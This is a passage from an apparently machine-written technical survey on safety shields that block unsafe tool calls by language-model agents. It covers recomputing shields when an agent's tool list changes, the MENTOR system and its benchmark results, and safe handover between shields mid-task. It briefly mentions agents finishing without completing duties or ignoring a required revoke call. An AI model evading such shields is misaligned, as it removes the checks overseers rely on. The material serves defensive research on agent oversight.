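A new tool doesn't always require a new translation. If the rule refers to effects such as "opens a link" and the tool has only known effects, the formula stays the same and the program just adds the tool's transitions. If the rule names individual tools, someone may have to rewrite the formula.

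### Reusing the old winning region

Removing a tool never enlarges the winning region W, so the new region lies inside W. The algorithm can restart from W instead of from all safe states and still find the new region, because it never removes a state that belongs to that region.

If the engineer has kept the counts of safe calls, the update can be quick. The program subtracts one from the count in each state of W where the old shield permitted the removed tool. If no count reaches zero, W is unchanged. In the example with 200 states, that takes at most 200 subtractions.

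The next table shows the counts in the link example when the server removes `revoke_link`.

| State | Before the removal | Without `revoke_link` | After L1 is gone | After L2 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | removed |
| L1 | 1 | 0 | removed | removed |

The algorithm stops with the region {N}, where `read_file` is the only call left. Until the algorithm finishes, the old shield is unsafe because it would still let the agent open a link, so the agent has to wait. Waiting is safe only if nothing can go wrong between calls.

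Adding a tool never shrinks the region W, so the old W is a lower bound on the new one. The old shield can keep working, with the new tool blocked, while a computer looks for a larger region.

One option is to start again from all safe states but skip the checks for states in W, which are sure to stay in the region. This finds the exact region, but the result can't be used until the computation finishes.

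The other is to grow W outward by adding every safe state from which some call is certain to lead into W, and to repeat this with the larger set. Each intermediate set is self-sustaining, so the shield can start using it at once. If the file-sharing server restores `revoke_link`, the first round adds L2 and L1 to {N}, and the shield is complete. But this method can stop too early. It would never find the strategy of renewing a database lock with two tools in turn, because that strategy doesn't lead back into the original W.

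An update that removes some tools and adds others can make W larger or smaller, so the old region is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the new one. The engineer can process the removals first, which gives a smaller region W⁻, and then the additions. W⁻ is a lower bound on the final region, so if the agent's current state lies in W⁻, the agent can resume work before the additions are finished.

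If the server replaces `revoke_link` with an equivalent tool called `unshare`, the removal shrinks the region to {N} and the addition restores it to {N, L2, L1}. An agent in L2 should therefore wait for the addition before anyone concludes that it is stuck.

An edited tool counts as a removal plus an addition. If an update adds an uncontrollable event, the region can only shrink, so the engineer should treat the update like a removal. If a new tool requires another state variable, the program has to rebuild the game over the new states before it can reuse anything.

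### From a company manual to a shield

To write the rules for a language-model agent, MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, starts from a manual written for human staff and a list of the agent's tools. In their main example, an agent books business trips under three rules. It must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

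Three language-model agents translate the manual into formal rules. A translator writes the rules, and an evaluator writes sample sequences of calls and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program lists the samples where the rules and labels conflict. The translator then revises its rules or contests a label, and an orchestrator settles the remaining disputes. The loop ends when no conflicts remain or after a fixed number of rounds.

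Requirements about the order of calls become LTL formulas. Let p mean that the agent checks the distance for a route, and q that it books a train or flight for the same route. The first rule is then

G(q → O p),

where G means "always" and O means "now or at some earlier time". A separate formula requires a confirmed booking before the agent finishes. Requirements about arguments, such as the travel class, become constraints for an SMT solver.

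A program turns the formulas into a game whose states record what the agent still has to do. It then marks the calls that are unsafe in each state and those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty. At runtime, another language model converts the user's request and any free-text results into labels the game can use. If the agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the check. For models whose token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can also suppress unsafe calls while the model is writing them.

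Anand and colleagues build a shield once for each manual and set of tools, then reuse it for every task. They translated the manuals with Claude Opus 5 on a subscription that cost $100 a month. They don't report how long the translation took, how large the games were or how long the games took to solve. At runtime, the most expensive labeling model they used cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task on the MANTRA benchmark.

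A weaker translator can save money but produce a worse shield. In one domain, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3 had a 64% chance of succeeding in all three runs when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and a 34% chance when Claude Sonnet wrote them. In another domain, Sonnet's rules did slightly better than Opus's.

The next table shows the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all five attempts when MENTOR gave its feedback as text.

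| Benchmark and domain | Agent | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA, operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| MANTRA, treating patients | GPT-5.4 mini | 49% | 63% |
| MANTRA, retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| MANTRA, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3 | 37% | 80% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | Qwen3 | 23% | 92% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less on MANTRA, between 3 and 14 percentage points. Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, Progent and a language model that judges each call. MENTOR had the highest average success rate in 14 of the 16 pairings of an open-weight model with a MANTRA domain, and AgentSpec was slightly ahead in the other two.

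The scorer for a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignores the arguments of tool calls. In the patient-intake tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 agent's runs that were scored as successful had registered a patient with data that contradicted earlier lookups. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run did so.

These results don't guarantee that agents follow the manual. The translation loop provides evidence, but not proof, that the formal rules match the manual, and the labeling model can mislabel a result. In the MANTRA tests, the shield also stopped blocking `done` after 25 calls, even if the agent still had duties left.

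### When the tool list changes under MENTOR

Anand and colleagues don't discuss changes to the tool list, but their rule format shows what such a change would require. Each basic statement in a formula, such as "the agent books a flight", refers to a named tool and may include a condition on the call.

- **Renaming a tool** requires editing the statements that mention it. The formulas and the game can stay the same.
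- **Changing an argument** may require new conditions and solver constraints. The game can again stay the same if the formulas do.
- **Removing a tool** changes the game. If `check_distance` disappears, the agent can never book legally, and `done` stays blocked until the agent reaches the preset limit on calls.
- **Adding a tool** may require new statements and formulas. Suppose the company adds `book_bus`. A call to it would match no existing statement, so the agent could book a bus without checking the distance, and the ticket wouldn't fulfill its duty to book.

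MENTOR would therefore need an extra rule that blocks each new tool until someone has revised the specification. The revision could be limited to the rules about trips, because the format groups rules by subject. But someone would have to retest the revised rules against the manual, and a changed formula would require a new game.

### Measured times after a change

Corsi and colleagues' robot shields took at most a few seconds on average to adapt to newly discovered obstacles. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) reports older measurements for shields built for neural networks that control simulated machines.

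One method searches for a simple controller that imitates the network, then uses a solver to find a set of states that this controller never leaves. If the set doesn't include every starting state, the method adds another controller for the rest. The shield allows the network's action if it leads to a state in the combined set. Otherwise it uses a simple controller's action.

After training the networks, they changed the environment and computed new shields on a desktop computer.

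| Change | Time for the new shield |
|---|---|
| The pole on a moving cart is 0.15 m longer | 239 seconds |
| A self-driving car must avoid an additional obstacle | 392 seconds |
| A pendulum is 0.15 m longer | 483 seconds |
| A pendulum is 0.3 kg heavier | 581 seconds |

Each network had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train, and the new shields made it possible to keep using the old networks. Likewise, nobody has to retrain a language model when its shield changes.

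These times don't carry over to tools, because the machines' possible actions stayed the same and Zhu and colleagues already had equations for the changed environments. The search for a shield may also never end. With some settings, the solver found no suitable set of states within two hours. A ten-minute wait would be acceptable for a server update scheduled overnight, but not for an agent that needs a newly loaded tool for its next call.

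### Looking only a few steps ahead

A shield can avoid full synthesis by checking only the states that the agent could reach soon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) does this while the agent is running. A new tool would be included in the next calculation, as long as someone had described its effects.

One test of the method used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The agent chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can be computed while the snake moves along a corridor. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. In earlier work, computing a shield in advance for a similar problem took about 6 hours with a lookahead of 10 steps. With a lookahead of 15, the agent never lost a training game through a collision.

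This method does not guarantee that the agent will stay safe forever. It estimates each action's risk within the lookahead and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. It always permits at least one action, even if all are dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues also give no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait.

A worst-case version for tools would be stricter, but it could still miss a trap beyond its lookahead. Looking k calls ahead is the same as stopping the winning-region algorithm early. Suppose the agent is in N and `revoke_link` no longer exists. Opening a link and then making two more calls breaks the rule, so a lookahead of three calls is enough to block `open_link`. With a lookahead of two, the shield would permit it, and the agent would then be unable to avoid breaking the rule.

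Looking ahead also takes much more computation when the agent has many tools. In the example with 50 tools and 4 outcomes per call, the agent could reach up to 200 states after one call and 40,000 after two. After three calls it might reach all 204,800 states of the larger model, and looking ahead would save no computation. The method therefore suits rules whose dangers appear within one or two calls, or models in which most calls lead to the same few states.

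### Simulating one call

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks only one call ahead, running each proposed call on a copy of a simulator before it reaches the real system. The paper mainly studies power grids in which some lines are already overloaded and the agent needs several steps to fix this. SiLR permits a step only if it overloads no additional line and makes no existing overload more than about 5% worse.

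A check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds on one processor core. Agents using SiLR removed every overload in all 120 test episodes. They succeeded in at most 96 episodes when the check added all the overloads into a single score, and in none when it accepted only steps that fixed everything at once.

If the simulator predicts the real grid exactly, SiLR guarantees that no additional line becomes overloaded, whatever the language model proposes. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix existing overloads. The 5% tolerance can also compound, letting an overload become almost 1.5 times as severe over eight steps.

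For an agent with changing tools, the main drawback of this method is the loss of lookahead. Without `revoke_link`, a simulation of `open_link` ends in L2. The agent hasn't broken the rule yet in that state, so the check permits the call. The method also needs a simulator for every new tool. The operator of a remote service may not provide one, and the guarantee wouldn't hold if the simulator were based on an outdated version of the tool.

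### Rechecking only the changed part of a plan

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a checker that tests an agent's plan whenever the agent changes it. The user first approves a task, specified as forbidden states, available resources, duties and permitted sequences of effects. When the agent adds or replaces a subgoal, the checker tests whether every sequence that the new subgoal allows is still permitted after the calls already made.

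In one example, an agent has to diagnose a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the program, but it must record a review before directing users to that version. If a revised plan omits the review, the checker rejects the plan before any users reach the unreviewed version.

Checking a change to the plan took a median of 84 microseconds on one computer, not counting the language model or the network. In tests on small, constructed cases, the system completed all 48 harmless cases and stopped all 48 in which the plan had drifted from the approved task. A simple list of permitted calls let 33 of the 48 drifted plans reach a forbidden state. The checker accepts at most 256 sequences of up to 64 effects per goal and blocks any plan that exceeds these limits.

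When the policy or a relevant part of the state changes, the agent can't act until the checker has approved the current branch of the plan again. A client could handle a tool update the same way. Someone would describe the tool's new effects, and the checker would examine the remaining plan instead of every state in the model.

This is less permissive than a shield, because the agent can use only sequences that its approved plan includes. Zhu and Wang also don't guarantee that the agent can finish its task. If `revoke_link` disappears while a link is open, the checker can block the outdated plan, but the file stays public. They don't claim that checking only the changed part is always faster, and they suggest that a full recheck may be better for small plans. Solving the whole game again may also be better when it has 40,000 transitions, because a computer can do that faster than a language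 model can write its next call.

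## How can a new shield take over in the middle of a task?

When a client finishes computing a new shield, the agent may be halfway through a task, with a link open or a booking unfinished. The client then has to replace the old shield while the agent is running, which is called a handover. The agent can break the rule during a handover even if both shields are correct.

### How the switch can fail

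When the switch happens, the agent may be in a state outside the new shield's winning region. Suppose `revoke_link` comes from a separate link server, and the user wants to disconnect that server. The old shield's winning region is {N, L2, L1} and the new one's is {N}. Disconnecting the server while the agent is in N does no harm. If the agent is in L2, the new shield can't keep the rule from there, although calling `revoke_link` just before the switch would have avoided the problem.

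The new shield may also need history that the old one did not record. Suppose the server replaces `revoke_link`, which closes whatever link is open, with `unshare(path)`, which closes only the link to one file. The new model has to record which file the agent shared, so it splits L2 into states such as L2(a) and L2(b). The old shield recorded only L2. If the client guesses L2(b) but the agent shared file a, the agent may call `unshare(b)`. The new shield then moves to N even though file a is still public.

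The client could treat both files as possible. In L2, the agent can still obey the rule by unsharing one file and then the other. In L1 it has only one call left, so it can't do this, even though L1(a) and L1(b) are both winning states in the new game. So if the client is unsure of the state, every possible state must lie in the new winning region, and the agent must also have calls that are safe in all of them. Here the client can find the file's path in its log of past calls, or ask the server which links are open.

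Sometimes no log contains the missing fact. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of hospital software that shows doctors and nurses which steps they may take next. A new regulation forbids prescribing medicine while a patient has unexamined test results, but the old software never recorded whether results had arrived. Carrying each patient's state over unchanged would mean assuming that there were no unexamined results. The paper's solution assumes that there may be some, and requires staff to examine them before the new rules start.

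### Keeping the old shield until the new one fits

Corsi and colleagues face this problem at every step, because their robot discovers obstacles as it moves and sees only a square area around itself. They compute each shield as if a fence surrounded the visible area, so the robot can always stay safe without entering terrain it can't see. After each step, their algorithm

1. computes a shield for the obstacles now in view;
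2. switches to it if the robot's current state lies in its winning region;
3. otherwise keeps the old shield and tries again after the next step.

In one example, the robot moves right and an obstacle comes into view, leaving the new shield with no winning states. The old shield still works because it keeps the robot inside the area that was visible earlier, which doesn't contain the obstacle. Some steps later, a new shield covers the robot's position and takes over.

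Corsi and colleagues prove that if a shield exists at the start and the obstacles never move, every action the algorithm permits leads to a safe state in which the algorithm again permits at least one action. The proof has two cases. If the algorithm has just switched shields, the robot is in the new winning region, where the new shield always permits at least one action. If it hasn't, the robot is still in the old winning region, because the old shield permits only actions that keep it there.

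The second case requires the obstacles to be stationary. If an obstacle moved into the old area, states that the old shield treats as safe could lead to a collision, and the robot would have no valid shield to fall back on.

For tools, the corresponding condition is the same as for default-deny. The tools the old shield relies on must still work as modeled, and the environment must do nothing new between calls. This condition holds if a server only adds a tool. If the old and new models have the same states, the switch then succeeds as soon as the new shield is ready, because adding a tool never shrinks the winning region.

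The algorithm can fail when a tool is removed without notice. If `revoke_link` disappears while the agent is in L2, the algorithm rejects the new shield and keeps the old one, which still depends on `revoke_link`. The old shield may then let the agent read a file and enter L1, where the only permitted call no longer works.

Waiting is therefore most useful when the client controls the timing of the change, such as when a user disconnects a server. The client can keep the link server connected until the agent is in N, then block `open_link` and disconnect. The wait should be short, because the old shield makes the agent revoke any link within two calls.

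Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, show what can happen when an old shield outlives its assumptions. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield kept its distance from each obstacle above the braking distance,

m·v²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed toward the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. They trained the controllers with F = 2 and then varied the vehicle. At F = 0.5, the true braking distance is four times what the old shield assumes. With the old shield, the vehicle crashed mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions in every setting, although with weak brakes the new shield intervened more often. Each run used one setting throughout, so the experiment didn't test a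 switch while the vehicle was moving.

### Planning the switch

Corsi and colleagues' algorithm waits until the robot happens to reach a suitable state. *Dynamic controller update*, a method from the control of discrete events, plans how to get there. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) describes how to compute a controller that is certain to reach a state where it can switch, and to switch safely. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, use the method to change a drone's mission during flight. They describe the switch with four events:

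- `hotSwap`: the update controller replaces the old controller;
- `stopOld`: the old rule stops applying;
- `reconfig`: the environment changes, for example because the drone loads new sensor software;
- `startNew`: the new rule starts to apply.

The update controller controls when the last three happen, but `hotSwap` can come at any moment, so the update controller must have a strategy for every state the old controller might be in. For a tool-using agent, `reconfig` could be the moment when the client disconnects a server.

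The engineer supplies models of the old and new environments, both rules, and a *state mapping* that says which new state corresponds to each old one. The engineer also writes a *transition requirement*, which restricts the order of the events and what may happen between them. The standard requirement is

G(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted),

which says that at least one of the two rules must apply at all times.

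A program combines all this into one game. The game begins with the old controller's behavior, and `hotSwap` can interrupt it in any state. From then on, the update controller must keep the old rule until `stopOld`, obey the transition requirement, and keep the new rule after `startNew`. The last three events must happen eventually, because otherwise a controller could stay safe by postponing the switch forever. An ordinary synthesis algorithm can solve this game. In *Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers*, Amram, Maoz and colleagues (2022) instead compute a separate "bridge controller" for the switch, using a method that finds a solution whenever one exists.

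In one of Zudaire and colleagues' examples, a drone carrying two packages receives new delivery routes and a new limit of two packages. Under the new routes it can't unload at its next stop, and picking up the package waiting there would exceed the limit. The update controller therefore delays the switch until the drone has unloaded under the old rules and picked up the waiting package.

Zudaire and colleagues tested four updates, the first and last of them on a real drone and the others in simulation.

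| New mission | Condition on the switch | Time to compute the update |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol two different areas | Between the two rules, avoid nearby obstacles | 7.4 seconds |
| Survey half of the original area because the battery is draining too fast | Don't replace the sensor software while a query awaits an answer | 1.8 seconds |
| Take a closer look at a possible fire | Restart the list of locations before the new rule applies | 36.8 seconds |
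| Search for a person in a red jacket | Between the two rules, only change height | 15 seconds |

The original controllers had taken at most 0.5 seconds each. The drones could keep flying their old missions while a computer on the ground worked out the update.

The patrol update had no solution under the standard requirement, because the old rule banned the drone from the new patrol area and the new rule banned it from the old one. Solving it required allowing a gap in which neither rule applied.

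The gap between the end of the old rules and the start of the new ones needs its own rules. When Nahabedian and colleagues computed the hospital update without a transition requirement, the result let a nurse give a patient medicine without a signed prescription during that gap. A transition requirement can also be too strict. If the new rules may start only for patients who have no prescription yet, there is no way to switch the others.

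The hospital software resembles a shield more closely than the drones do, because it only determines which steps are available, and the staff choose among them. Nahabedian and colleagues solved ten updates to four business processes, the largest with 18 activities. A language-model agent might be less cooperative than the staff. If it keeps proposing calls other than `revoke_link`, the shield can refuse them but can't make the agent revoke the link, so the client may have to make that call itself.

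### Duties left by the old shield

Some rules require an action without setting a deadline, such as "answer every request eventually". If the update comes between a request and its answer, the new controller may have no record that an answer is due. The method of Zudaire and colleagues drops such duties unless the transition requirement preserves them. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) requires the new controller to fulfill them. A monitor runs alongside the old controller and records which duties are open, so the new controller can start with that list.

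Finkbeiner and colleagues tried 21 updates between specifications for robots, communication protocols and other systems. In 17 of them, a single new controller could take over at any moment, but in the other four a switch was possible only from some states. One of the four replaced a controller that shares a resource among several clients. At the time of the switch, the old controller might still have to grant a client's earlier request, but the new rule allowed access only after a new request.

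Losing a duty could let a language-model agent finish without doing its job. If a handover reset MENTOR's shield to its starting state, for example, the shield would no longer block `done`, and the agent could leave a trip unbooked.

### Switching between known configurations

In *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, Macktoobian and Wonham (2022) prepare for every switch before the system starts. They model each configuration (a set of active components) and add events that switch between configurations. They then use supervisory control theory to build one supervisor for the whole system. A switch can begin only in certain states. When a user requests one, an algorithm searches backward from such a state for a path along which the supervisor can force the system there from its current state. If no such path exists, the algorithm reports that the switch is impossible.

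One example is a factory with two machines and two buffers, where only one buffer is active at a time. The supervisor has 78 states. In the worked case, the second machine has broken down when the request arrives. The shortest path to the switch has six events. Someone repairs the machine, which then takes three workpieces out of the active buffer and finishes two of them.

This approach would suit a link server that the engineer knows about and that may connect or disconnect at any time. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar tool, because the engineer needs a model of the tool from the start. Dynamic controller update also needs a model of the new tool, but only once the tool has arrived.

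### A procedure for tool-using agents

Together, these methods suggest a procedure for a client to follow when its tool list changes. Nobody seems to have tested a handover between shields on a language-model agent, so the procedure as a whole is an inference. The last column of the table lists the closest test of each step.

| Step | What the client does | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Fetches the list and compares it with the approved definitions | SchemaCaps compared definitions from real server releases |
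| Block | Blocks new and edited tools; after a removal or an edit, holds all calls until a new shield is ready | Progent blocked language-model agents' calls, but their tools didn't change |
| Map | Translates the old state into the new model, using its log and the server's own records | Nahabedian and colleagues, on business processes |
| Synthesize | Computes the new shield | MENTOR's shields guarded language-model agents, but existed before the task began |
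| Test | Checks that the new shield can keep the rule from every state the agent might be in | Corsi and colleagues, on a simulated robot that knew its exact state |
| Switch | Installs the new shield, or lets the agent finish its open duties first | Zudaire and colleagues, on drones |

If the current state fails the test but the old tools still work, the agent can continue under the old shield until it reaches a state that the new one covers. If the old tools no longer work, as when `revoke_link` is gone while a link is open, a person or another program has to close the link.

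Another option is to relax the rule. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method for doing this after the environment has violated an assumption. The method searches for a new specification that fits what happened and weakens the system's guarantees as little as possible, so that a controller exists again. In the paper's case studies, it found specifications that kept all the original guarantees. For the link rule, a weaker version might let the agent alert the file's owner when it can't revoke a link. A person should approve any such change because it alters what the shield protects.

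The switch has to be indivisible. Zudaire and colleagues' software reads the old controller's state, installs the new controller and sets its starting state without letting anything happen in between. If a client let a call through during these steps, the old shield could approve `open_link` just after the client had copied the state N, and the new shield would have no record of the link.

### Calls in flight

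A call is in flight when the client has sent it but has not yet received the result. Zudaire and colleagues' drones avoid switching while a call is in flight. They don't replace sensor software that has yet to respond to a request, and in the fire mission the update controller waited for the drone to reach its next location before starting the new rule.

An MCP client could do the same by sending no new calls and waiting for the outstanding results before it maps the state. But a result may never arrive. Suppose the agent is in L2 and calls `revoke_link` just as the server removes the tool, and then the connection breaks. If the server executed the call, the agent is in N. If the server rejected the call, and rejected calls count toward the limit, the agent is in L1. If the request never arrived, the agent may still be in L2. In general, after losing the result of call a in state q, the client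 has to consider all the states in

{q} ∪ T_old(q, a) ∪ T_new(q, a),

where T_old and T_new give the possible outcomes before and after the change. T_new must include rejection if the new server no longer accepts the call.

Only N is winning without `revoke_link`, so the client has to find out what happened, for instance by asking the server for its list of open links. Repeating a lost call without checking can be dangerous, because a payment might go through twice.

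### Calls made before the client knows

A client can't start a handover until it detects a change. Until then, the old shield keeps checking calls to tools that may no longer work as modeled, even if the client's tool list still counts as fresh.

The client can shorten this period by fetching the list just before any call that makes the agent depend on another tool. For example, it would check that `revoke_link` still exists before allowing `open_link`. The server could, however, remove `revoke_link` a moment later.

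Servers could prevent some of these errors by refusing calls based on an outdated tool definition. Each call would include a hash of the definition the client had approved, and the server would refuse the call if the definition had since changed. This works only if the server is honest and updates the definition whenever the tool's behavior changes. The shield's model would also have to include refusal as a possible outcome of a call.

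An engineer could instead plan for sudden removals by adding an uncontrollable event that can remove `revoke_link` at any time. But the event could occur while a link is open, so the region would shrink to {N}, and the shield would never let the agent open a link.

A notice period would avoid this. Suppose the server's operator guarantees that `revoke_link` will work for at least one more call after the client learns of its removal. As soon as the notice arrives, the shield blocks `open_link` in N and permits only `revoke_link` in L2 and L1. One call then returns the agent to N, so before the notice arrives, all three states are winning again. The operator's guarantee keeps the old model accurate until the handover is complete, as the stationary obstacles do in the robot's case.
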